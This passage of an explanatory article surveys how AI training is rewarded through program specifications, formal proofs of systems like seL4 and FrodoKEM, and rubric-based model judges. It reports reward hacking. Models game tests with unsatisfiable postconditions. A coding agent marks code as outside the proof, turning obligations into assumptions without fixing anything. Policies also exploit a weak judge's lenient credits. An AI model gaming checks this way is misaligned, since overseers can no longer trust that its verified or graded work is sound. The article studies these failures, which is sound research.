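However, the reward can't require more than the reference does, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an earlier commercial model, wrote the references. *SpecRL* gives an example of a weak reference for a method called `findItem`, which searches a list for a name and reports whether it found the name. The reference requires only that the name is in the list *if* the method reports finding it, so a method that always answers "not found" would satisfy it. A model trained with a reward like the one in *Re:Form* added that the method must report finding the name if it is first in the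 list. This specification was stronger than the reference and received the full reward, so covering the remaining positions would not have increased the reward.

*SpecRL* replaces the reference with tests that a specification should *reject*. A language model proposes inputs for an existing program, the program runs on them, and the language model then suggests plausible wrong outputs. For a method that returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty, four such tests are:

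| Input | Real output | Wrong output | Specification A | Specification B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 14 | Accepts | Rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 100 | Accepts | Rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 3 | Rejects | Rejects |
| Empty list | −1 | 99 | Accepts | Accepts |

Specification A requires a non-empty list and a result at least as large as every number in it. Specification B has no precondition and also requires the result to be in the list if the list isn't empty. The reward is 0.5 for a specification that the program provably satisfies, plus 0.5 times the share of wrong outputs the specification rejects. A gets 0.625 and B gets 0.875. A third version that also required −1 for an empty list would get 1, so the model can always get a higher reward by adding the missing clause. In the `findItem` case, the reference specification rejected two of eight wrong outputs, the one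 with the clause about the first position rejected five, and the one from SpecRL's model rejected all eight.

Huang and colleagues compared the rewards on 232 longer programs that the models hadn't seen in training. The table gives results in percent for 7-billion-parameter models with eight attempts per program.

| Training | Programs verified | Wrong outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 11.2 | 21.4 |
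| Imitation, then reference-based reward | 14.2 | 20.0 |
| Imitation, then test-based reward | 16.8 | 27.0 |

The paper reports relative improvements of 50% and 26% over imitation. Both are gains of five to six percentage points, and the first amounts to 13 more verified programs. The last column must include specifications that failed verification, since its figures couldn't otherwise exceed those in the column before it.

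Without the verifier, a model could easily game the tests by writing a postcondition that no output can satisfy, which would reject every wrong output along with every right one. When Huang and colleagues removed the reward for verification from a smaller model's training, its postconditions rejected more wrong outputs (29.4%, up from 22.2% with one attempt), but fewer of its programs verified than after imitation alone.

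Neither reward measures what the programmer wanted, because both start from a finished program. The earlier temperature program that starts from 0 returns 0 for the readings −3, −8 and −5. *SpecRL* would record 0 as the real output, and the correct answer, −3, could become one of the "wrong" outputs that a good specification has to reject. A model could then earn full reward for describing the bug precisely. *SpecRL* acknowledges that it measures quality relative to the program. This approach is reasonable for documenting code that already works, but it can't show whether new code does what its user asked.

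### Writing specifications from a request

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can capture an intention, using 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. The model reads each problem in English and writes a precondition and a postcondition for Verus, but not the program itself. The specification passes only if it gives the right verdict on every concrete test case. Each problem has, on average, 80 valid inputs, 21 invalid inputs, 78 correct outputs and 55 wrong ones.

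The invalid inputs and wrong outputs come mainly from "hacks", in which contestants devise inputs to break one another's programs. If a program fails on such an input, its output becomes a realistic wrong answer. For example, a search for the *first* 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 should return position 1 (counting from 0), but a specification that only requires the position to hold a 20 would also accept 3.

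| Model | All cases right | All valid inputs and correct outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |

The gap between the columns represents specifications that accept everything they should but also accept something they shouldn't. The gap is nearly 19 points for GPT-5.3-Codex, so tests made only of correct examples would have missed many weak specifications. Some of the remaining specifications failed because they rejected valid answers, as one convoluted postcondition did, and others didn't compile. These were leading models in early 2026, and newer ones may well do better.

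A model can solve a problem and still write a faulty specification for it. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems that have only one correct output for each input and for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a faulty specification. The model wrote a correct Python program for 153 of them. When it reviewed its own specifications, it also approved 49 of the 191 that compiled but failed the tests.

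Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, report much lower scores on easier problems. Models wrote specifications in Rocq, a proof assistant, for 164 short Python exercises, and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded on 28.0%. But the test also requires a model to prove that each specification accepts hundreds of correct outputs. When the researchers wrote the specifications themselves and had Gemini do the proofs, only 30.5% passed. Gemini's specifications did almost as well as the researchers', so the low score largely reflects the difficulty of the proofs. Another 36 of Gemini's specifications failed before the proof stage because they didn't compile.

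Yang and colleagues also tested ten wrong outputs per exercise, which eliminated none of the specifications that had passed the earlier stages. They suggest that simple exercises leave little room for a specification to be too weak. The procedure may also be lenient, because a proof is attempted only if a model first classifies the specification as accepting a wrong output. If that classification is mistakenly negative, a weak specification gets through. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this by running the specification on the test.

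Both measurements require examples with known correct answers. Codeforces has many because thousands of contestants have tried to break one another's programs, but a team building new control software for an infusion pump does not. Even with a large set of examples, a specification can pass every test and still be wrong on an untested input.

### Whether a proof can replace reading the code

Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, made the optimists' case in a December 2025 essay. He predicted that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream use, because the main obstacle has been the expert labour of writing proofs, which models are becoming good at. If a model invents facts in a proof, they do little damage because the checker rejects the proof and the model tries again. People could then stop reviewing AI-written code line by line and concentrate on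 the specification. Kleppmann accepts that the specification would then be the hard part, but he expects writing it to take far less work than writing the proof.

Experience with verified code, including lean-zip and HACL*, supports much of this. A specification can also be much shorter than the program it describes. For example, a specification for finding the highest temperature needs only two conditions, however complicated the code is, and a reader can check two conditions more reliably than a thousand lines of code.

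A specification is itself formal code, and people write it as carelessly as any other code. The errors in libcrux were not subtle. Symbolic Software traces the wrong rounding constant, 1664, to the function directly above, where it is correct, and the false lemma to a copy of the one-bit version in which someone forgot to change the 1 to 12. Working out the specification's result for an input of 0 would have revealed the first error, but a proof tool doesn't prompt anyone to do so.

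Specifications also take time to write. *Re:Form* cites an estimate that two computer scientists need about 220 hours to specify 50 beginner-level programs. Having a model write the specification saves that time, but the person who requested the program still has to read it, and many can't read Dafny. They can more easily judge examples, such as whether −3 is the right answer for −3, −8 and −5. Before training starts, a developer can run the specification on those examples, with both right and wrong answers. The proof then covers every untested input, provided the specification is right about those inputs too.

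Using one model to write both the specification and the program adds another risk. If the model misreads "highest" as "furthest from zero", it may make the same mistake in both, and the proof will succeed even though the program is wrong. When different people or models write them separately from the same request, a misreading by one is more likely to make the proof fail. If the model can also weaken the specification, rewarding it only for passing verification works against this safeguard.

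## Why large safety-critical proofs give a poor signal

When the specification is right, a verifier's result on a finished proof is about as reliable as a check can be. Process supervision also needs results for the intermediate steps, and these are much harder to interpret. The difficulty grows with the size of the software and is greatest for systems such as operating-system kernels, where a failure can do the most harm and a proof is most valuable.

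### Inputs that no test tries

The temperature program that starts from 0 fails any test that contains only negative readings, but tests are much less likely to find some other errors. Suppose a pump controller needs the size of the difference `d` between two sensor readings, where `d` is a 32-bit whole number. A model writes "if `d` is negative, replace it with −`d`". Such numbers run from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the lowest one has no positive counterpart. On most computers, negating it returns the same negative number, so the line is wrong for one of the 4,294,967,296 possible values.

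If a training run tests the line on a million random values, its chance of finding the error is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{2^{32}}\right)^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00023$$

or about one in 4,300. A verifier that models 32-bit arithmetic would find that it can't prove the result is never negative, and it could give the lowest value as a counterexample.

An experienced tester would try the extreme values anyway, but that only helps with inputs people know to suspect. If a fault appears only for one particular pair of 32-bit inputs, a tester could have to search all 2<sup>64</sup> pairs, which would take about 584,000 years at a million tests per second.

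*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), a report from the German security company secunet, describes a less extreme case. AI coding agents wrote and verified security software in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for formal proof. One program implements FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme meant to resist quantum computers. The agent's code packed two bits into each coefficient, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. The code passed the official test values for that version. It also passed the verifier, because the agent had proved only that the code couldn't crash or read outside its memory. Test values for the larger versions exposed the error, so testing was still useful alongside the proof.

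### What a rejection means

A verifier can reject a correct program, as it did with `Find` when line 9 was missing, and it can give the same message for a real error. The loop below gives a patient `n` doses of 2 ml each, where `n` is at least 0, and the last line asserts that the total is right.

```
given := 0;  i := 0;
while i < n
  invariant 0 <= i <= n
  invariant ...
{
  given := given + 2;  i := i + 1;
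}
assert given == 2 * n;
```

The table shows what happens with different choices for the missing invariant.

| Missing invariant | Code | What the verifier can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| `given == 2 * i` | As printed | Nothing, so it accepts the program |
| The total is even | As printed | The final claim |
| `given <= 2 * n` | As printed | That each pass preserves the invariant, and the final claim |
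| `given == 2 * i` | Adds 3 ml instead of 2 | That each pass preserves the invariant |

The total is always even, but that invariant would allow 100 ml after three doses, so it is too weak to prove the final claim. The invariant `given <= 2 * n` is also true throughout every real run. But the verifier checks every state that satisfies the invariants, including one with `n` = 3, `i` = 0 and `given` = 6. The next pass would raise the total to 8, so the verifier reports that the loop may break the invariant.

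The program that overdoses the patient gets the same message. A label based on that message would be the same for both programs, and one based on the number of errors would rank the overdosing program higher.

The solver may also fail to prove a true claim. Philipp gave the agents instructions for sorting each unproved obligation into one of five causes: a real bug, a missing contract, a weak loop invariant, a missing *frame condition* (a statement of what the code leaves unchanged), or a limit of the prover. Only the first means the program is wrong. The agents tried low-effort repairs before giving the solvers more resources. Even so, the solvers couldn't prove two true claims, one about byte positions and one about transposing an 8 × 8 grid of bits. Their output showed only that the obligations were still open, and an agent eventually proved both in Isabelle.

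Step labels can depend on the solver's time limit. If the solver needs 40 seconds to verify a step, the step will be labelled wrong under a 30-second limit, even though it would pass under a 60-second limit. Training on such labels would favour steps that solvers finish quickly, which saves computation but discourages the attempts needed to prove hard obligations.

Despite these ambiguities, the finished collection from Philipp's agents passed all 49,280 of its proof obligations. An agent that misreads an error message can try another repair and run the verifier again. But in training, a mistaken label changes the model whatever caused the rejection, and nobody goes back to find the cause.

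### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, put it at 8,700 lines of C and about 600 lines of assembly code, supported by roughly 200,000 lines of Isabelle proof. The original verification took about 20 person-years.

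The proof has three layers, from top to bottom: an abstract specification of what each kernel operation may do, a more detailed executable specification, and the C code. A *refinement* proof shows that a lower layer does only what the layer above allows. In a simplified example, the top layer might allow the kernel to run any program that is ready, the middle layer might require it to run the first program on the ready list, and the C code would follow pointers through memory to find that program. The C proof then depends on the pointers forming a list, a property that every other operation that changes the list must preserve. If a step fails because nobody has proved this property yet, the checker rejects that step even though the missing work belongs in another file or layer.

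Such chains of dependencies are typical of large proofs. *PROMISE* (Ahn, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) cites another verified kernel, CertiKOS, which has nearly 200,000 lines of proof for fewer than 7,000 lines of code. The PROMISE system searches existing proofs for places where the goals changed in a similar way, and gives those fragments to an ordinary language model without additional training.

The written proofs show little of the reasoning behind them. For example, one seL4 theorem is that swapping two capabilities, tokens that give a program rights over part of the system, leaves no dangling pointers. The human proof has three commands. The first unfolds the definition of the swap, the second alternates between two automatic methods until nothing changes, and the third is `done`. None states an intermediate result. To judge a step, a person or a PRM needs the list of goals before and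 after it, which can only be obtained by replaying the proof in Isabelle.

In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed the proofs, and their results show that Isabelle's acceptance of a single command can be weak evidence that the command helps the proof. For example, to prove that *x* ≥ 0, a command may apply the rule "if *x* > 5, then *x* ≥ 0" and leave *x* > 5 as the new goal. Isabelle accepts this because the rule is true. But if *x* is 2, the original goal is true and the new one is false. For one theorem about adding signed numbers, their model proposed 8,445 steps. Of these, 44.2% led to goals that duplicated others, and automatic tools found counterexamples to 52.3% of the remaining goals. Only about 27% of the proposals survived both filters.

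Rejected commands were just as hard to interpret. Isabelle rejected 69.8% of the 7.77 million steps logged on 241 theorems that the system failed to prove. About 60% of the errors came from citing a fact that didn't exist in that context, and fewer than 2% were timeouts. A step that cites a wrong name can still be based on a good idea. The system built by He and colleagues repairs rejected steps by substituting facts with similar names or by pairing the cited facts with other common commands. These repairs led to proofs of 24.7% of the 77 theorems for which the model initially proposed no valid step.

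The number of commands isn't a useful measure of progress either. For a theorem about handling memory faults, the human proof is one long command, while the system built by He and colleagues found a proof with 29 steps. A reward for each accepted step would give the longer proof 29 times as much credit for proving the same theorem.

Checking steps is also slow. In the part of seL4 that connects the specification to the C code, one step can take over a minute because of everything it depends on. Suppose a proof has ten steps of one minute each, and a developer samples eight continuations after each of the first nine to get Monte Carlo labels. The continuations would contain 8 × (9 + 8 + … + 1) = 360 steps, which would take six hours to check for one proof. Running them in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. He and colleagues reduced the computation by caching,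 which avoids rerunning unrelated proofs.

### What trained models prove

Both Zhang and colleagues, whose system is called AutoReal, and He and colleagues trained small models on seL4's existing proofs.

| | Zhang and colleagues (AutoReal) | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems tested | 660, from one theory file in each of ten proof categories | About 2,860, including some from parts of seL4 absent from training |
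| Proved | 341 (51.7%) | 2,167 (77.6% as reported) |
| A hard subset | 13 of 46 in C refinement | About 20% of 393 with proofs over ten lines |
| Help at test time | The definitions and lemmas that the human proof used | Search, counterexample tools and automatic provers |
| Training data | About 200,000 human steps with written explanations | 181,887 pairs of a goal state and the human's next step |
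| Reward for steps | None | None |

The systems were tested on different theorems with different kinds of help, so the percentages don't show which is better. AutoReal had up to 256 attempts at each theorem, and with five attempts it proved 37.1%. It was also given a list of relevant definitions and lemmas, which is a large hint because finding them is much of the work. On one set of 105 theorems, removing the list lowered its success rate from 54.3% to 22.9%. Its 341 successful proofs contain only 670 steps, about two each on average, so they provide little evidence about long proofs.

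The 77.6% success rate that He and colleagues report is probably a little too high. They list 2,167 successes and 692 failures, which gives 75.8%. They also report 89.0% on their main test set, but the 811 successes and 199 failures they list there give about 80%. The system again did worse on long proofs, since the theorems it proved account for only 36.2% of the human-written proof lines. It still proved far more theorems than Sledgehammer, Isabelle's standard tool for calling automatic provers, which proved 40.3% by itself.

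Neither system uses Isabelle's verdict on a proof step as a training reward. For AutoReal, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B explained each step of the human-written proofs, using the goals before and after it. A copy of the same model then learned to write proofs with such explanations. Isabelle checked only the finished proofs, at test time. Zhang and colleagues don't report a model trained on the same proofs without explanations, so it is unclear whether the explanations helped. He and colleagues use Isabelle's verdicts to guide the search for a proof but not to train the model, and they leave reinforcement learning to future work.

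Both models learned only by imitating human-written proof steps, which works well on seL4. Without an automatic prover, the seven-billion-parameter model from He and colleagues proved none of the theorems before training and 59.8% after it. No one has yet tested whether rewarding individual steps would help on such proofs.

These results also don't show the limit of what current models can do. He and colleagues gave the swap theorem to Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, and both failed after about a minute of reasoning, but neither could work with Isabelle for hours as a coding agent can. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, a post from the F* proof language project, reports that agents have been able to write hundreds of thousands of lines of programs and proofs since late 2025. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* is more cautious, reporting that the coding agent Claude Code completed many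 complex proof steps independently but still needed a person to manage the project.

### What the proof takes for granted

A complete proof still depends on assumptions about the machine that runs the program. *What the Proofs Assume* lists them for the seL4 kernel. The proof assumes that the hardware works, that about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors are correct, and that about 1,200 lines of start-up code leave memory in the right state. It also assumes that devices with direct access to memory don't overwrite the kernel. The proof that secrets don't leak doesn't cover timing, so a program might still learn something from how long an operation takes. The proof no longer assumes that the compiler is correct on processors where a separate tool verifies the compiled code.

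A written list of assumptions is valuable because it shows engineers what to review by other means. A reward based on the proof can't replace that review, since the reward is the same whether or not the assumptions hold.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for failures of this kind in three research systems that keep data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in or around the *shim layer*, the code that connects the verified program to the network and disk. Three were in the verification tools and two were in specifications. They spent more than eight months looking and found none in the verified protocols, so the proofs had worked for the part that programmers find hardest.

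Every 1,000 events, a server called Verdi wrote a new copy of its state to disk, but a bug made it erase the old copy before the new one was safely stored. A crash between the two operations lost the data. The bug was in the unverified code for saving and recovery, so labeling proof steps could not have revealed it.

Another Verdi bug appeared in code generated from a verified function. When one server fell behind, the function built a list of the entries it had missed, calling itself once for each entry. If the server was more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of stack memory and crashed. The function's logic was correct, but the proof didn't model memory use, and tests with a smaller backlog would also have passed.

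A model can exploit the boundary between verified and unverified code. After Philipp forbade the agents from assuming unproved claims, one agent marked code in many places as outside the proof, which turned what it had to prove into assumptions without fixing the code. Banning these marks automatically wouldn't work because some code, such as network connection handling, has to stay outside the proof, so the project relied on written instructions and human review.

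### The Warsaw landing

Requirements can also contain assumptions about the physical world. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and ran off the end of the runway. One crew member and one passenger died. The aircraft's computers prevented the pilots from using the spoilers, panels that reduce lift, and the thrust reversers until they detected a landing, because using them in flight is dangerous. According to an account published by the University of Bielefeld, the computers required either of two conditions:

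- both main wheels were on the ground;
- one main wheel was on the ground and turning at a speed equivalent to at least 72 knots.

Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-211 D-AIPN, Tuesday 14 September 1993* reports that the right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the runway and the left one nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. In between, the aircraft travelled 755 metres at an average of about 163 knots without spoilers or reversers. The 3 mm of standing water on the runway may have kept the right wheel from spinning fast enough to meet the second condition.

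*Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* supports the main point with the official finding that the nine-second delay came from a touchdown so light that the left leg didn't compress enough for the computer to recognise a landing. It also mentions heavy rain and a strong tailwind, so the landing logic wasn't the only cause. The 72-knot rule is less certain, because Aviation Safety Network links that speed to the wheel brakes instead.

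According to the Bielefeld account, the computers met the requirement exactly. A verifier would have accepted code that kept the spoilers locked for those nine seconds and rejected code that released them, although the aircraft needed them released. The requirement was based on the assumption that an aircraft on the runway would soon have both legs compressed or a wheel turning quickly. Checking that assumption takes knowledge of wet runways and crosswind landings, which the code and its proof don't contain.

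### Evidence beyond the proof

Safety certification therefore concerns the whole system. DO-178C is the guidance for certifying airborne software, and its supplement DO-333 covers formal methods. ISO 26262 is the functional safety standard for road vehicles. In conference abstracts published by seL4 (2026), Ihor Kuz of the software company Kry10 says safety certification aims to assure that the risk of failure is acceptably low. Kry10's safety manual for a system built on seL4 starts from hazards such as corrupted memory and faulty inputs, and describes how to protect a safety function from each. The kernel's proof supports only part of that argument, mainly the claim that a fault in one program can't spread to another.

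The formal specification also has to match the written requirement. In Philipp's project, an agent implementing SSH, a standard for secure remote connections, swapped two fields in the formula for session keys. Every proof obligation passed because none of them included the formula. The error appeared only when the program exchanged its first encrypted message with OpenSSH, an independent implementation.

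Agents save work on the code and its proof. A junior developer needed about six weeks to write a FrodoKEM program and prove that it couldn't crash, while an agent's comparable version took about six hours of supervision, though this is only one comparison. A person still has to check the specification against the standard.

Rules can require weaker evidence even when a developer already has a proof. June Andronick, who heads the seL4 Foundation, reports in the same abstracts that an early draft of the European cybersecurity standard for operating systems didn't mention formal verification. The maker of a verified kernel would still have had to run a source-code analysis tool or use a memory-safe language to comply. The drafters have since accepted her three proposals to include formal verification, but the standard isn't final.

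## Rubrics and model judges where nothing can be run

Most medical advice, legal argument and open-ended writing cannot be checked by running a program or proving that it meets a specification. The most common substitute is a *rubric*, a list of written criteria for marking an answer or a step. A *model judge*, a language model that scores another model's output, decides which criteria the answer or step meets, and the result becomes the training reward.

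*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 65 kg patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The reference answer multiplies his base deficit (a measure of how much base his blood lacks) by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq). But it recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is dangerous.

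Suppose a model writes two answers. Answer A miscalculates the product as 870, but recommends 150 mEq and warns against correcting too fast. Answer B multiplies correctly and says the acidosis is severe, but recommends giving all 780 mEq at once. The table shows how they score on four of the paper's seven criteria, using the paper's weights for essential, important and optional criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
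|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Shows that 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose corrects only part of the deficit | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Says that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis | 0.3 | No | Yes |

The reward is the weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

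where *w*<sub>j</sub> is the weight of criterion *j*, and *c*<sub>j</sub> is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets it and 0 if not. Answer A gets 1.7/2.7 = 0.63 and answer B gets 1.0/2.7 = 0.37.

A rubric helps the judge separate two answers that both read well and record why it scored them differently. Without one, the judge would give each answer an overall mark, usually from 1 to 10. Both might get a 7, and the model would learn nothing from the difference between them.

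The second criterion concerns a reasoning step, but the reward still applies to the whole answer. Training that favours answer A therefore also reinforces its incorrect multiplication, as with the incorrect subtraction in the baker example.

### Marks with and without a rubric

Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI collected about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science rubrics, both from reference answers, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on the questions, using the small commercial model GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

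The study compared three ways of using criteria. The first applied the same four general criteria, such as "concise" and "free of factual errors", to every question, and did worst. The second used each question's own rubric and the weighted sum above. The third used the same rubrics, but the judge read all the criteria together and gave a single mark from 1 to 10.

The third version did best. Compared with training on overall marks given without a rubric, it produced relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians, and of 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The HealthBench result is not fully independent of the training, because GPT-4o-mini marked both the training answers and the test. A model that had learned to produce answers GPT-4o-mini marks highly would therefore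 do well on both. GPQA-Diamond avoids this problem because it has an answer key.

A further experiment trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

| Reward during training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Overall mark | 23.9 |
| Overall mark, with a reference answer for comparison | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9 |
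| Physicians' rubric | 34.8 |

Compared with overall marks, the best rubric improves the result by 12 points, but just showing the judge a reference answer improves it by nearly eight. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric "significantly surpasses" marking against a reference answer, though the difference is 0.3 points.

The single mark's success is a problem for process supervision because a single mark gives no separate verdict on any step. The weighted sum does give separate verdicts, but the wording of some criteria may have hurt its performance. The paper says that criteria about common mistakes are phrased positively, so that avoiding a mistake adds 0.9 to the weighted sum. But in the bicarbonate rubric, the criterion about a common mistake begins "Does not mention the risks" of rapid correction. If the judge took it literally, answer B would gain 0.9 for leaving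 out the warning, which would raise its reward to 1.9/3.6 = 0.53, above answer A's 1.7/3.6 = 0.47.

### Who writes the criteria

A model can also write criteria without a reference answer. In *Compute as Teacher* (2026), Jayalath, Goel and colleagues have the model in training answer each question eight times. A frozen copy from before training merges the eight answers into one and writes at least five yes-or-no criteria that describe the merged answer. GPT-4o then marks each original answer against the criteria, and that answer's reward is the share it meets.

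The table compares this with training on physicians' criteria. In the last column, the judge decided only whether an answer was equivalent to the merged one. To produce the scores, GPT-4o graded answers to 500 held-out HealthBench conversations against physicians' criteria.

| Model | Before training | Own criteria | Physicians' criteria | Equivalent or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
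| Qwen 3 4B | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.18 |

The models' own criteria did better than the physicians' on one model, equally well on another and slightly worse on the third. The standard errors are about 0.01, but they account only for the choice of test conversations, and results from a second training run might differ by more. The last column is a weak baseline for judging rubrics, because two long answers to a health question are rarely equivalent in every respect. A strict judge would reject almost all answers, leaving the model little to learn from.

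Criteria based on the merged answer also worked better than criteria based on the question alone (0.38 against 0.34 for Llama). But merging can't remove a mistake that all eight answers share, and it can keep details that none of them should contain. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor dictates notes on a 71-year-old stroke patient and asks for a formal admission record. The criteria, written by Qwen 3 4B, require the record to list a statin among his medicines and to state that he has had no chest pain, recent falls or recent travel. The doctor mentioned none of these, so a model can meet the criteria only by inventing medical findings.

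Reference answers don't prevent such errors either. A science question in Gunjal and colleagues' data asks how "immulcifiers", presumably a misspelling of "emulsifiers", affect solubility. The reference answer doesn't mention them, but the rubric requires an explanation of how they work. An answer could lose credit for pointing out that the word doesn't exist.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), reports less favourable results for criteria written by models. On 1,147 hard pairs of answers, judges were on average 27% more accurate when they used human-written criteria. The survey also cites Shen and colleagues (2026), who found that carelessly generated rubrics reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, a test of model judges, from 55.6% to 42.9%. The HealthBench results don't contradict this, because they average over ordinary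 conversations, in which many answers differ in obvious ways. The hard pairs differ in ways that a model writing the criteria is likely to overlook.

### Criteria for individual steps

The survey distinguishes criteria for a finished answer from criteria for the steps that led to it. One method it describes, SRaR, finds the step responsible for meeting or failing each criterion and credits or penalises that step. In answer A, the false multiplication would lose credit and the warning would gain it. Another, AutoRubric-R1V, takes its criteria from steps that recur in successful attempts at a problem, so it may penalise a sound but unusual approach. A third, LongTraceRL, applies its criteria only to attempts that end in a right answer, so a wrong answer can't earn credit through well-presented steps.

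These methods direct the reward more precisely, but a person or model still has to decide what a good step contains. They help most when grading a step is easier than producing it. For example, a judge can check whether an answer contains "780" without being able to work out how to treat acidosis, because the criterion supplies the number.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) suggests how much knowledge a rubric can supply. Before training, a seven-billion-parameter model met about 25% of the weighted criteria for medical questions, and 75% when it could read the criteria first. A criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" supplies no such help, because the judge has to know whether every statement is true, which may take more knowledge than writing the answer did.

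### Judges that mark wrongly

Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a rubric reward can mislead. The judge may credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may omit something important even if the judge marks correctly. To measure judging errors, they had a panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, mark the same answers on the same criteria. The panel never influenced training.

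They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, they calculated the weighted share of criteria newly credited by the training judge since the previous test that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with panel before training | New credits the panel rejected |
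|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A rising share alone doesn't prove that the model was exploiting the judge more, because a constant number of random mistakes would make up more of the new credits as genuine improvements ran out. But random mistakes wouldn't explain why the weak judge's rewards kept rising after the panel's had levelled off. The share also rose by about 25 percentage points when the team trained 14- and 32-billion-parameter models against the weak judge in medicine, so the problem wasn't limited to the small model.

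The 53,447 mistakes were split about evenly among three kinds. The judge gave credit for meeting only part of a criterion, for something the answer only implied, or for something related to what the criterion required. In the bicarbonate example, it might credit the calculation because the answer includes the phrase "using the base deficit formula", even though it doesn't show the result. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as many.

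Training against the weak judge still helped somewhat. On HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, the medical model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.316. A developer with only the weak judge would have done best to stop at about step 200, but would have seen no reason to stop in that judge's scores.

The panel is an imperfect check. Against the pass or fail labels of medical and science experts, its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on a measure of agreement where 100 is perfect. The strong judge scored about 80, and the weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. These differences are small compared with what happened in training, probably because the experts had labelled answers from older GPT-4 models, which hadn't been trained against either judge. Testing a weak judge on such answers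 can therefore make it look safer than it is.

### A sign of when to stop

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that doesn't require a stronger judge. They place the rubric in the prompt, have the model write ten answers to each question, and measure how probable the model finds those answers with and without the rubric. The *self-internalization gap* is

$$\Delta = \text{average}\left(\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}\right)$$

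where ℓ is the average log-probability of each fragment of text in an answer. Suppose that it is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, a gap of −0.3. If later answers score −0.7 and −0.6, the gap has narrowed to −0.1. The model has become more likely to write, without seeing the criteria, what it would write if it could see them.

In all four main runs, the gap followed the panel's rewards, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. It was narrowest within 100 training steps of the panel's highest reward, while the training judge's reward peaked at or near the end of every run. With the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing partway through training, so a developer could have used it to decide when to stop.

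The measure needs a rubric but not a judge. If the rubric omits something important, the gap can keep narrowing while the answers get worse.

### Rubrics that leave things out

This seems to have happened even with the strong judge. The panel compared the medical model's answers from before and after training. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. The table gives the panel's average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

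| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

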